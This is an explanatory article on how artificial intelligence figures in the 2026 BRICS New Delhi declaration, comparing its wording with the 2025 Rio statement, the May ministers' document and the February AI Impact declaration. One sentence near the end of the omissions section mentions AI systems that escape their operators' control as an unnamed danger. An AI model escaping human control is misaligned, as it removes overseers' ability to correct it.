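# Artificial intelligence at the 2026 BRICS summit in New Delhi

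## What BRICS is and what happened in New Delhi

BRICS is a group of eleven large emerging economies whose leaders meet once a year. The name comes from the initials of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The first four formed BRIC in 2006, on the margins of the UN General Assembly, and held their first summit in Yekaterinburg, Russia, in 2009. South Africa attended its first summit in 2011. The 18th summit took place in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September 2026. India hosted it as chair, the member that runs the group for a year. At the summit, the leaders adopted a joint declaration that includes passages on artificial intelligence (AI), and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, proposed an open-source AI community under Chinese leadership.

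### Members and partners

Most of the growth is recent. ThePrint's *Xi, Putin and key Global South leaders heading to New Delhi* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency PTI, dates the entry of Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to 2024 and that of Indonesia to 2025. It credits the eleven with about 49.5 per cent of the world's people, 40 per cent of its GDP and 26 per cent of its trade. (The GDP figure only works after adjusting for local prices. At market exchange rates the share is a good deal smaller.)

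DW's *India looks to steer BRICS away from anti-Western turn* (2026) calls Saudi Arabia's status in BRICS "somewhat ambiguous" but notes that official BRICS materials generally list it as a member. The Presidency of South Africa and India's state broadcaster both counted it as a full member before the summit, so BRICS is usually said to have eleven members.

Ten more states are "partner countries": Belarus, Bolivia, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, Uganda, Uzbekistan and Vietnam. Partners attend part of the summit but do not adopt its declaration. In the 2026 text, reproduced in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026), "the Leaders of BRICS countries" thank the partners for their contribution.

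### How the group decides

BRICS has no founding treaty and no permanent secretariat, so nobody is employed year-round to draft its texts or follow up on them. The chair writes the draft, and the leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, negotiate over it. They usually reuse earlier text. For example, the second paragraph of the 2026 declaration opens with the same sentence as the second paragraph of BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025).

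Every member must accept the final text, so any one of them can block it, and this nearly happened in 2026. When the foreign ministers met in New Delhi in May, they failed to agree on a joint declaration, and India issued its own document instead. Defence24's *BRICS summit reveals fault lines over Middle East* (2026) reports that this document pointed to differences among "some members" over the region. Two days before the leaders arrived, PTI still could not tell whether there would be a joint statement. The Hitavada's *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration with consensus* (2026) describes back-channel talks that lasted until the last moment because Iran and the UAE had both hardened their positions on the war in West Asia.

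The quarrel was about the war. The governments' consent to the other parts of the text, including those on AI, is real but may not reflect strong support. A government fighting over how a document describes a conflict next door has little reason to spend effort on a paragraph about technology that places no burden on it. Enlargement is another reason for caution in reading the text. Mihaela Papa, who directs the BRICS Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told DW that going from five members to eleven has made consensus harder to reach.

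The yearly change of chair is the other weak point, as the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, acknowledged at the summit. The Pioneer's *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration as Modi seeks stronger Global South role* (2026) reports that he asked for a mechanism to stop initiatives from losing momentum when the presidency changes. He also asked for a secure digital repository recording who is responsible for each decision, its deadline and its progress. (The Global South usually means the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East.) BRICS has no secretariat, which would presumably keep such a record already.

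China takes over as BRICS chair in 2027. The chair writes the first draft of texts for negotiation, so China can start from a proposal that Xi made as a guest in New Delhi. *Xi concludes India visit with five initiatives for greater BRICS co-op* (Xie, Zhang and Xian, 2026) reports that Xu Feibiao, a researcher at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, believes Xi's speeches on the two days together outline the direction of the Chinese presidency. The article appeared in Global Times, a state-run newspaper, so it is a fair guide to how Beijing wants people to see the plan but a poor one to how others received it.

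### What a declaration commits a government to

The New Delhi summit declaration does not legally bind the BRICS members to anything. Its title alone does not settle this, because the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever it is called. In the 1978 *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf* case between Greece and Turkey, the International Court of Justice accepted that even a joint communiqué could bind states, depending on its terms and the circumstances in which the governments drew it up. The Court found that the communiqué in that case did not commit Turkey to accept its jurisdiction.

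A BRICS declaration falls well short of that test. In the opening paragraphs of the 2026 text, the leaders recognise, reaffirm, commend, encourage and welcome. Treaty drafters write that the parties "shall" do something, and they add clauses on ratification and entry into force. Summit declarations of this kind have no such clauses, and no member could take another to court for ignoring a declaration.

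A leaders' text can still have some force, mostly through what officials do next. Ministries can use a sentence in it as a reason to hold a meeting, write a plan or ask for money, and later negotiators can quote it. A government that has accepted wording in New Delhi will also find it a little embarrassing to argue the opposite at the United Nations. At the Rio summit of July 2025, the leaders issued a separate statement on the global governance of AI. NDTV (2026) reported that the document from the foreign ministers' meeting of May 2026 committed the members to implementing that statement. The commitment is weaker than it sounds, because India issued the May document without consensus on the whole text.

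How much the resolutions achieve depends on follow-up. According to The Hitavada, Modi told the other leaders, "It is now our responsibility to translate these resolutions into tangible results."

### The two days

The summit opened on Saturday 12 September with a closed session for members only, due to start at 2:35 pm. The leaders adopted the declaration that afternoon, and Business Standard's *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus* (2026) went online at 4:40 pm. PTI's preview had said the summit would culminate in the declaration's release. Modi announced the adoption at the end of the day's deliberations. The declaration covers a very broad range of subjects in 140 paragraphs, and AI is a small part of it. The summary by Xinhua, China's state news agency, has one sentence on AI. Zhang (2026) edited that summary for Guangming Online as *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit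 in New Delhi*.

Xi spoke in the same Saturday session. According to Xinhua's *Xi says BRICS world's most influential platform for emerging markets cooperation* (2026), he called for cooperation on AI and open-source development. He also told BRICS countries that they were welcome to take an active part in the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai whose founding agreement 29 countries had signed in July. Xinhua is a good source for what Xi offered, but it is unlikely to report an unenthusiastic response from other countries, and the session was closed.

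On Sunday 13 September, Xi proposed five initiatives. Xinhua's *Xi proposes initiatives on "greater BRICS" cooperation* (2026) lists them as AI, trade and investment facilitation, digital industry, smart manufacturing and talent development. The open-source AI community is part of the AI initiative.

Accounts seem to conflict on where Xi gave this second speech. ChinaTechNews.com's *AI To Smart Manufacturing* (2026) relays a post by Xu Feihong of the Chinese embassy in India, who placed it in the "second session". Russian coverage of President Vladimir Putin's speech that day uses other names for the meeting. RIA Novosti's *Путин назвал главные преимущества БРИКС* (2026) calls it a BRICS+ session and the closing event of the summit, and RAPSI's *Путин* (2026) calls it "outreach/BRICS Plus".

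These are all the same meeting. The Indian foreign ministry's timetable, reported by PTI, lists one leaders' session each day, with members alone on Saturday and members joined by partner countries and other invited states on Sunday at 10:50 am. Xinhua labels the Saturday meeting "Session I", which makes Sunday's the second, and paragraph 4 of the declaration thanks India for hosting the "Outreach/BRICS Plus Dialogue segment". The timing of Xinhua's report on the five initiatives also fits this timetable. It is timestamped 14:54 Beijing time (12:24 in Delhi), about an hour and a half after the Sunday session was due to begin.

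So Xi made the five proposals on Sunday, the day after the members had finalized the year's declaration, and to a wider audience than the members who adopt BRICS texts. Their adoption of the declaration cannot count as agreement to his proposals.

Attendance was much better than in Rio, where six of the eleven heads of state stayed away, by DW's count. Xi had not visited India for seven years. The table combines the list in News On AIR's *All preparations in full swing for two-day BRICS Summit 2026 beginning Saturday* (2026), published two days beforehand, with the meetings Dash (2026) recorded on the final day in *BRICS Summit 2026*. For Brazil and Saudi Arabia, it shows the ministers News On AIR had announced.

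| Member | In the group since | Represented in New Delhi by |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 2006 | Foreign Minister Mauro Vieira (as announced) |
| Russia | 2006 | President Vladimir Putin |
| India | 2006 | Prime Minister Narendra Modi |
| China | 2006 | President Xi Jinping |
| South Africa | 2010 (first summit 2011) | President Cyril Ramaphosa |
| Egypt | 2024 | President Abdel Fattah El-Sisi |
| Ethiopia | 2024 | Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed Ali |
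| Iran | 2024 | President Masoud Pezeshkian |
| United Arab Emirates | 2024 | Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi |
| Saudi Arabia | 2024 (status ambiguous) | Foreign Minister Prince Faisal bin Farhan Al Saud (as announced) |
| Indonesia | 2025 | President Prabowo Subianto |

Dash mentions the prime minister of Malaysia, the president of Kazakhstan and the vice-presidents of Uganda and Nigeria among the attendees from partner countries. The presidents of the Philippines and Burundi, which are neither members nor partners, also came.

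### Two New Delhi declarations

Two documents from 2026 are called the "New Delhi Declaration", and both deal with AI. India hosted the meetings that produced them, so a careless writer can easily attribute the wording of one to the signatories of the other.

Two declarations have similar names. The New Delhi Declaration is the BRICS text of 12 September, formally titled "Building for Resilience, Innovation, Cooperation and Sustainability", which covers UN reform, terrorism, trade and many other subjects. The "New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact" (the AI Impact declaration) came out of the AI Impact Summit in February. It deals only with AI, and about 90 countries and organisations endorsed it, many of them with no connection to BRICS. Modi announced the February summit at the BRICS session in Rio in 2025, in a speech published on PMIndia, the prime minister's website.

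The quickest way to tell the similarly named declarations apart is by the month, then by who agreed to the text. The year also helps, because BRICS issued a Delhi Declaration in 2012 and a New Delhi Declaration in 2021, both when India was chair, and the G20 adopted a New Delhi Leaders' Declaration in 2023.

### Four terms

*AI governance* covers the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. These range from safety rules for a hospital's diagnostic software to treaties between governments.

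*Compute* means the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models. Training a leading model takes a great deal of compute at once. Answering a question with the finished model takes less, but the total grows with the number of users.

An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training that determine its answers. A ministry or a university can run such a model on its own machines and adapt it to a local language without sending data to the developer. It may still not know what data the model was trained on, and it still has to find the computing power.

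*Open-source AI* is AI that anyone may use, study, change and share. Under a strict definition, the developer must release the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for others to understand how it built the system. Officials often say "open-source" when they mean open-weight, so a government that offers open-source AI could be offering all of these or only the weights.

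### What different kinds of evidence can show

An adopted text is the best evidence of what all eleven governments were willing to endorse. Because consensus drafting favours wording that no government objects to, the text is weak evidence of how much any of them cared. It also cannot show that anything happened afterwards.

A speech commits only the speaker's government. Xi's invitation to join WAICO shows that China wants members, but not whether Brazil or India wants to join.

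A signed agreement names its parties and can create legal duties if its terms say so. Many treaties bind a state only after it ratifies them, and many memoranda between governments disclaim legal force. To judge whether an agreement is binding, a reader can check who signed it, whether its verbs express obligation, and whether it has entered into force.

Measurements do not depend on a government's stated intentions. A test of a model's performance, or a count of the chips in a country's data centres, can contradict confident claims in a communiqué. But such figures go out of date within months, and a model's score on an English-language test may be a poor guide to how well it would serve a clinic in Addis Ababa.

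## What the New Delhi Declaration says about AI

The first 28 paragraphs of the declaration do not mention AI in Xinhua's Chinese full text, *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（全文）* (2026). They cover BRICS itself, reform of the UN and the international lenders, trade, sanctions and the start of the security agenda. The governments treated AI mostly as a development issue and put the main passage on it in the third part, on economic growth, next to passages on undersea cables and network research.

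Accounts of the declaration differ in how much prominence they give AI. webindia123's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation on growth* (2026) calls it "a key pillar" of the declaration. The headline of Sputnik Türkiye's *140 maddelik BRICS sonuç bildirgesinin tam metni* (2026) highlights Palestine, Cuba and local currencies instead. Xinhua's Chinese summary, *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（摘要）* (2026), names AI in only two of its 46 paragraphs, one of them about industry, so "key pillar" seems to overstate AI's place in the declaration.

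### The main passage

Xinhua's summary gives the passage in three sentences. In Zhang's English wording, the first says the leaders recognise that AI presents "immense opportunities" for economic growth and sustainable development. The English sentence ends with "for all", its only hint about who should benefit. It states a belief that almost any government could sign.

In the second sentence, the leaders say that using AI for growth and social well-being is crucial to a just, fair, equal and prosperous future for all countries, particularly those of the Global South. Equality here mainly means equality between countries. The sentence treats AI as a way for the Global South to catch up and does not mention that AI could widen the gap, for instance if most of the income went to the few countries that own the leading models.

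In the third sentence, the leaders acknowledge the World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, which China holds in Shanghai, and its contribution to international cooperation and to "AI for good". This is the most specific of the three sentences, since it names an event and a city, but it concerns only what the conference has already contributed. Acknowledging that contribution does not commit a government to attend the next conference or support its organisers' proposals.

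webindia123 reports that the members called for international cooperation to ensure that AI remains safe, secure, inclusive and reliable. This is the declaration's closest wording to AI governance, and Xinhua's summary leaves it out. A safe system does not harm people through its own faults, a secure one withstands attackers, and a reliable one works as well in use as it did in testing. Engineers can check for all three, at least roughly. Whether a system is inclusive depends on who can afford it and whose languages it handles, which is partly a question of politics and money. The call for cooperation sets no standard for any of these qualities and makes nobody responsible for checking them, so each government can go on using its own definitions.

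It is less clear whether the leaders endorsed wider access to AI resources. The foreign ministers' document of May stressed cooperation to make these resources more accessible, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*. Xinhua's summary of the September declaration does not mention access. BRICS drafters tend to carry wording forward from one text to the next, so the declaration may include similar language that Xinhua's editors cut, along with the call for safety.

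Even if the leaders repeated the ministers' phrase in full, it would commit them to little, because "AI resources" could mean chips, trained models, datasets or skilled people. Advanced chips are scarce and expensive, and private companies own most of them. A government could instead run a training course for civil servants, which costs very little by comparison, and fairly say that it had made AI resources more accessible.

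The declaration's strongest wording on inequality is in paragraph 15 of Xinhua's full text, which does not mention AI. In it, the leaders recognise that inequality within and between countries lies behind most of the problems that the UN's 2030 development goals address. They say they are determined to act collectively and take practical steps against it, and they note a proposal from South Africa and Brazil for an international panel on inequality. Neither this paragraph nor the AI passage sets out a plan to use AI against inequality.

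### Sorting the clauses by verb

The table sorts the AI clauses and some nearby digital clauses by their verbs and by whether they name anyone. "Recognise" is the published English verb, "call for" is webindia123's paraphrase, and the other verbs are translated from Xinhua's summary.

| Verb | What the clause covers | Actor named | Body or event named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise | AI's opportunities for growth and development | None | None |
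| Point out | Importance of using AI for a fair future, especially in the Global South | None | None |
| Call for | Cooperation to keep AI safe, secure, inclusive and reliable | None | None |
| Acknowledge | Contribution to AI cooperation | None | Shanghai AI conference |
| Commend | Start of work at an industrial centre that runs exchanges on AI | UN Industrial Development Organization | BRICS Centre for Industrial Competences |
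| Acknowledge | Work on smart factories, standards and training | None | BRICS working group on smart manufacturing and robotics |
| Reaffirm commitment | Cooperation on people-centred digital health | BRICS members | None |
| Encourage | Nomination of national branches of a research institute | All BRICS members | BRICS Institute of Future Networks |
| Note | Proposal for a digital ecosystem cooperation network | China | Proposed information portal |

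As reported, none of these clauses specifies a deadline or a sum of money. The only request to every member that an outsider could check is to nominate a national branch of the Institute of Future Networks. The institute deals with network research, and the clause about it does not mention AI. The word "commitment" appears once, for a commitment to cooperate on digital health.

Diplomats pay attention to the differences between these verbs, and "note" expresses the least support. The UN General Assembly decided in 2001 that "notes" and "takes note of" express neither approval nor disapproval. BRICS is not bound by UN drafting rules, but many of the same foreign ministries write both kinds of text, so they are unlikely to have used the word by accident. The leaders noted China's proposal for a digital network, just as they noted the South African and Brazilian proposal for a panel on inequality.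 This put both proposals on record, which their sponsors can use later, without supporting either one.

The Chinese and English versions of the declaration do not match exactly, so the verbs that express approval need some care. In paragraph 3 of the English text in El Ciudadano, the leaders "recognise" the contribution of partner countries. Xinhua's full Chinese text uses a verb closer to "commend" there, and uses the same verb in paragraphs 4 and 5, where the English text says "commend".

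The two versions differ more in paragraph 7. The English has "a brighter shared future for the international community", while the Chinese has the "community with a shared future for mankind", one of Xi's best-known slogans. So the English sentence on the Shanghai conference could well be a little less warm than the Chinese one. The Chinese translation is unlikely to have turned a firm promise into a vague one, since it is warmer than the English in these examples.

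### AI elsewhere in the declaration

Xinhua's summary mentions AI under only one other subject, industry. The leaders commend the BRICS Centre for Industrial Competences, set up with the UN Industrial Development Organization, for starting work. The centre runs exchanges on how emerging technologies such as AI can support industrialisation. The leaders also acknowledge seven specialised working groups on industry, and single out the one on smart manufacturing and robotics for its efforts on smart factories, shared solutions, common standards and training.

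This is fairly practical compared with the main passage. Officials and engineers from several countries already meet in these groups, and a factory manager in Ethiopia or Indonesia might learn something useful from a worked example. But the groups still exchange only experience, and the leaders' praise adds no equipment or funding.

The evidence that the declaration links AI to health and energy is the webindia123 headline, which lists both among the subjects of AI cooperation. Xinhua's summary has passages on both subjects, but neither mentions AI. The health passage reaffirms cooperation on digital health systems, a term that covers everything from electronic records to video consultations, with or without AI. The energy passage concerns secure supply and a fair transition, and does not mention the electricity that data centres use.

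The declaration covers education in its part on culture and contacts between peoples. webindia123's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration calls for stronger people-to-people ties* (2026) lists education, tourism, sport and youth affairs among the areas where members want more exchanges. In Xinhua's summary, the leaders praise a BRICS alliance for vocational education as a platform for sharing information. Neither account connects education with AI, though vocational colleges are an obvious place to retrain people whose jobs AI changes. Xinhua's summary has nothing on AI and employment. It doesn't mention farming or rules for data at all, so it doesn't show whether the declaration applies AI to them.

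Two of the digital passages, on undersea cables and on networks, cover things that AI services rely on. The leaders recognise undersea cables as an important basis for digital connections between countries, and they support further dialogue and voluntary cooperation on them, in line with each country's circumstances and priorities. The passage on networks contains the nomination of institute branches and the Chinese proposal that the leaders only noted. Better cables would help a hospital in one country use a model running in another, but they would do little for a country that wanted to train its own model, because training needs chips and electricity first.

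In Xinhua's summary of the science passage, the leaders reaffirm that they will develop "new quality productive forces", a phrase Xi introduced in 2023 for growth driven by advanced technology. The English text may well use a blander phrase, given what happened to paragraph 7 in translation. In either language, the passage is about innovation in general.

A few early paragraphs address issues related to AI without mentioning it. Paragraph 10 of Xinhua's full text lists technological change among the major challenges facing the world, along with geopolitical tension, migration and climate change. Paragraph 12 condemns the spread of hate speech, disinformation and misinformation as modern forms of discrimination. It does not mention generative AI, which makes all three easier to produce.

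In paragraph 22, the leaders say that unilateral sanctions deepen the digital divide. This is the closest the first 28 paragraphs come to addressing export restrictions on AI chips, which are a serious obstacle for some members, especially China. The leaders call for the removal of unlawful sanctions in general and do not mention chips. Members that can still buy advanced chips from American companies have reason to prefer the general wording.

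### Did the leaders commit themselves?

In paragraph 2 of the text in El Ciudadano, the leaders commit themselves to "strengthening cooperation" in politics and security, in economics and finance, and in culture. AI falls under the second heading, so in a loose sense they have committed themselves to cooperating on it. That is too weak a basis for saying that they committed to AI governance, wider access and less inequality, because the same reasoning would turn every subject in the 140 paragraphs into a commitment, whether or not it was a priority.

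The declaration's AI clauses are too vague for a citizen or another member to say in 2027 that a particular government had broken its word. On governance, the leaders called for cooperation but did not say what rules it should produce. On access, the May wording refers to making resources "more accessible" but specifies no amount, recipient or supplier, so a government could meet it by doing almost anything. On inequality, the leaders expressed determination in a paragraph about another subject, while the paragraph about AI only describes a fairer future.

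BRICS can be much more definite when its members want a particular institution to take a particular step. In paragraph 18 of Xinhua's full text, the leaders urge that the increase in national quotas agreed in the International Monetary Fund's 16th review take effect as soon as possible. In paragraph 20, they demand the immediate restoration of the World Trade Organization's two-stage system for settling disputes and back Ethiopia's and Iran's applications to join. Most of these demands are aimed at outsiders, which makes agreement easier. An equally precise sentence on AI access would probably have to specify which members should share chips or models with the others, and at whose expense.

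In closing remarks reported in IANS's *New Delhi Declaration gives clear direction to shared resolve* (2026), Modi said that the declaration gives "clear direction to our shared resolve", a more modest description than "committed". That is about right for AI, though the direction is very broad. In short, the leaders recognised AI's value for development and called for cooperation to keep it safe and inclusive.

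### What is missing

It is harder to establish what the declaration omits than how it is worded, because Xinhua's summary leaves out ten of the first 28 paragraphs and shortens most of the others. Terrorism, for example, is in the declaration but not in the summary. The cuts follow a pattern. The editors dropped all three paragraphs that praise India's work as chair (4, 5 and 6) but kept the sentence in paragraph 20 that praises China for removing tariffs on goods from 53 African countries. They also removed the South African and Brazilian proposal from paragraph 15.

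The general paragraphs on security do not mention military AI. In paragraph 25 of Xinhua's full text, the leaders express concern about growing nuclear danger and call for a revival of arms control, but they do not mention AI in the command of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Xi and the American president, Joe Biden, agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The BRICS leaders could have repeated that statement, which would have added the support of Russia and India, two other countries with nuclear weapons.

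Paragraphs 23 and 24, on preventing conflict and on rising military budgets, do not mention AI either. In the security part of Xinhua's summary, the only technology the leaders discuss at any length is the group's shared constellation of remote-sensing satellites, which they praise for its social and economic uses. The summary covers security so briefly that it is weak evidence of whether the declaration addresses autonomous weapons.

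In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up an international scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all member states. The paragraphs on UN reform in Xinhua's full text of the declaration do not mention either body, though they call for a larger role for developing countries and, in paragraph 14, a stronger General Assembly. The AI passage in Xinhua's summary does not mention them either, and the only AI forum it includes is the Shanghai conference.

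That passage also doesn't mention India's AI Impact Summit of February. As chair, India probably included its own summit in the declaration, but Xinhua had little reason to keep it in the summary. Xinhua may have left out the UN bodies too, so their absence from the summary is weak evidence that the declaration doesn't mention them.

Xinhua's summary also does not mention any specific danger from advanced models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or systems that escape their operators' control. A negotiator could later argue that "safe" and "secure" cover all of these, but the words are broad enough to apply equally to a faulty chatbot on a tax office's website. Without a named danger, members do not have to agree on which systems are dangerous or whether companies should have to test them before release.

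The declaration does not endorse Xi's proposal for an open-source AI community, which he made the day after the declaration was adopted. The copy that Xinhua published on 14 September is dated 12 September. The declaration could have endorsed WAICO, which Xi had promoted in the members' session, but Xinhua's summary does not mention it.

The summary's omission of China's new AI organisation is more informative than its omission of weapons or the UN. The summary mentions a Chinese biodiversity fund, a Chinese trade forum on standards, and even a collection of industrial case studies from a Chinese centre, which the leaders only noted. Editors who kept the case studies are unlikely to have cut a sentence in which eleven governments welcomed the AI organisation, so the declaration probably had no such sentence.

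Zhang reports that the leaders gave "full support" to China's BRICS presidency in 2027. That is the strongest backing for China in the summary, and it covers chairing the group and hosting the next summit. A government can support China's presidency and still object to any draft China writes as chair, including one on AI.

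## How the AI wording compares with earlier texts

The AI passage of September 2026 closely follows a paragraph in the BRICS foreign ministers' document of May. That paragraph borrows much of its vocabulary from the AI Impact declaration, which about 90 countries and organisations endorsed in February 2026. BRICS leaders had also adopted a long statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, but judging by published accounts, very little of its detail reappeared in 2026.

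### The Rio statement of July 2025

The *BRICS Leaders' Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is a separate document several pages long. In *BRICS leaders issue landmark statement on global AI governance*, a report for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, Sun (2025) describes it as the first text on the subject that BRICS leaders adopted by consensus. The leaders call its contents "guidelines" and restrict them to civilian uses of AI. Military AI's absence from the general security paragraphs of the New Delhi text is less surprising because the leaders had already set the topic aside a year earlier.

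The leaders wanted to strengthen the international governance of AI through the UN system, and wrote that fragmentation and duplication "must be avoided at all costs". That is strong language for BRICS, and a government reluctant to join a new body such as WAICO could quote it. But the same passage also recognised "complementary roles" for regional frameworks and for those that include companies and civil society, which WAICO's founders could quote in support of the new body.

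They also promised more effort to get the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance working. The panel's job is to supply evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects on society. Both bodies were still plans until the General Assembly passed resolution 79/325 the following month. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) traces both to that resolution.

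The leaders supported every country's right to write its own AI rules, build up its own research and pursue "technological autonomy". This is in slight tension with the UN's central role, because if national frameworks come first, a rule agreed at the UN applies in a country only as far as its government accepts it. The leaders did not settle which should prevail, and probably did not want to.

The leaders wanted developing countries to have secure access to good-quality data, subject to laws on privacy, intellectual property and national security, which cover much of the data anyone would want. They were more specific about intellectual property, writing that copyright protection "against unauthorized AI use must be in place", with fair payment and transparency about what goes into a model and what comes out. Under this principle, a developer that trained a model on a Brazilian newspaper's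 archive would have to disclose that and pay. Neither the February declaration nor the ministers' document addresses this principle.

The leaders encouraged open-source development, in line with national policies, partly so that outside researchers could inspect and audit AI systems. They also favoured open models that need few resources. Some agreed BRICS language therefore supported Xi's proposal for an open-source AI community, though that language came from the previous year's summit. The leaders wanted public authorities, standards bodies and UN agencies to take part in work on technical standards, and warned against standards that shut small companies and developing countries out of the market.

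They came closest to addressing compute when they called for easier access to AI technology and "critical components". They presumably meant chips, among other things, but did not name them.

The Rio leaders were also much more willing to name dangers. They listed fraud, cyberattacks, fake images and audio, job losses, and biased systems, for which they wanted independent audits. They included a guideline on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They worried that a few actors would control it, which would increase inequality and create new kinds of dependence. They did not discuss the possibility that humans might be unable to control AGI, although elsewhere in the statement they insisted that humans keep "ultimate authority and oversight".

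The single passage from New Delhi is more fairly compared with the AI paragraph in the main Rio de Janeiro Declaration than with this whole statement. The same leaders adopted that declaration at the same summit, and it also underlines the significance of the separate statement. TASS's *Global AI governance must address needs of all nations* quotes the AI paragraph's opening, in which the leaders call AI a "milestone opportunity" and say its governance should reduce risks and meet the needs of all countries. According to MLex's *BRICS leaders call for global efforts for AI governance at Rio summit* (2025), they wanted global governance with the UN "at its core". The AI passage in Xinhua's summary of the September declaration has no such phrase.

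### The ministers' document of May 2026

The foreign ministers' meeting of 14 and 15 May ended with the *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026) rather than a joint declaration. However, AT News' *BRICS Ministers of Foreign Affairs Adopt Joint Statement* presented the document's 63 paragraphs as a common position.

For AI, that mistake is fairly harmless. The document marks members' reservations with an asterisk, and only paragraphs 26, on Gaza, and 29, on the Red Sea, have one. Paragraph 49, on AI, does not, so no member recorded an objection to it.

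Two of the five sentences in the ministers' May paragraph clearly reappear in September. In the first, the ministers recognised an "immense opportunity" for growth and sustainable development. The leaders' sentence, in the English version that Zhang edited, is the same apart from a plural. In the fourth, the ministers "acknowledged" the Shanghai AI conference and its contribution to cooperation. That English verb supports the suspicion that the leaders' sentence is less warm in English than in Chinese. The ministers had accepted the mention of Shanghai four months before the summit, and before anyone had signed WAICO's founding agreement, so Xi did not obtain it by coming to New Delhi.

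The second sentence is harder to trace. In it the ministers listed what international cooperation on AI should do:

- make AI resources more accessible, while ensuring safety, security, inclusiveness and reliability
- make AI systems more energy-efficient
- support science and innovation
- develop trustworthy technology
- use AI for economic growth and social good
- reduce potential risks

They considered all this essential to a just, fair, equitable and prosperous future for all countries, especially those of the Global South. The matching sentence in Xinhua's summary ends the same way but includes only growth and social good from the list.

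The September declaration probably does call for wider access to AI resources, and Xinhua's editors probably shortened the sentence. The call to keep AI safe, secure, inclusive and reliable, which webindia123 reported, lists the same four qualities in the same order as the ministers' text from May. In that text, they were the second half of a phrase whose first half was about access, and negotiators are unlikely to have kept one half and deleted the other.

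No second report covers the other two sentences, and Xinhua's summary mentions neither. In the third, the ministers congratulated India on the February summit, and the leaders probably kept this in some form. In the fifth, the ministers committed themselves to implementing the Rio statement. The fifth matters more because it is the paragraph's only commitment and its only link to what the leaders had agreed on copyright, standards and the UN. If the leaders repeated it in September, they renewed all of those agreements. The Rio statement still stands without it, but an official who wanted to cite a recent promise to implement that statement would have to rely on a document that India issued as chair.

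In paragraph 50 of their document, the ministers recognised that AI creates jobs but can also displace workers and increase inequality. Xinhua's summary has nothing similar. In September the leaders praised exchanges on AI at the BRICS Centre for Industrial Competences. In May the ministers had encouraged members to join the centre without mentioning AI. The May text also does not include the request for national branches of the Institute of Future Networks or China's proposal for a digital network. A declaration of 140 paragraphs can include material from many specialised meetings, so these additions do not necessarily mean that anyone changed position over the summer.

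### The AI Impact declaration of February 2026

The ministers did not invent their list. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) has seven pillars, which the Indian hosts called chakras, and each came with at least one voluntary project or set of principles:

- Democratising AI resources: a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, on access to basic AI resources.
- Economic growth and social good: a Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI from one region to another.
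- Secure and trusted AI: a Trusted AI Commons, which collects tools, benchmarks and best practices.
- Science: an international network of institutions that use AI in research.
- Access for social empowerment: a platform for exchanging knowledge and practices.
- Human capital: principles for retraining workers and a playbook on workforce development.
- Resilience, innovation and efficiency: principles for efficient AI systems and a playbook on infrastructure.

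The endorsers only "take note" of most of these, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in a short text. Even on security, they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" along with technical solutions and suitable policies.

The February text overlaps extensively with the ministers' paragraph. "Economic growth and social good" is the name of a pillar, and the phrase remains in Xinhua's summary of the September text. Access to AI resources, trustworthiness, science and energy efficiency match four other pillars. The ministers also reused most of a sentence from the February conclusion, which said the summit "will contribute to strengthening international cooperation", and kept the future tense although the summit had ended three months earlier.

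The endorsers include the United States and China. The copy on the website of India's embassy in Belgrade lists all eleven BRICS members except South Africa, but only four of the ten partner countries (Bolivia, Cuba, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan).

Reports of the total range from 86 to 91, partly because they count different things. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported a total of 88 countries and international organisations on 21 February. *88 Nations & Organisations Sign The New Delhi Declaration On AI* (2026), a blog's copy of a news report, identifies two of the 88 as organisations, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, which leaves 86 countries.

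Two days later the total was 89, according to Werner (2026) in *New Delhi Declaration Unites 89 Countries Behind Global Vision*. His headline describes all 89 as countries, but the embassy's list has 87 countries and the same two organisations. By 24 February Telangana Today was reporting 91 countries and organisations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives the same figure. The difference between 86 and 91 is therefore the two organisations plus three late endorsements. The embassy's list stops at 89, and South Africa could be one of the last two endorsers.

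The American endorsement is the surprising one. The United States had refused to sign the declaration of the previous summit, in Paris in 2025, according to *Developments in the internet governance environment in February 2026* (2026) by DENIC, which runs Germany's .de internet domain. In New Delhi the White House official Michael Kratsios spoke against the UN's planned Global Dialogue, and the declaration his government endorsed does not mention the UN's work on AI. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, found the omission "particularly striking". The UN's work was topical because the General Assembly had appointed the scientific panel's 40 members on 12 February, a week before the endorsers met.

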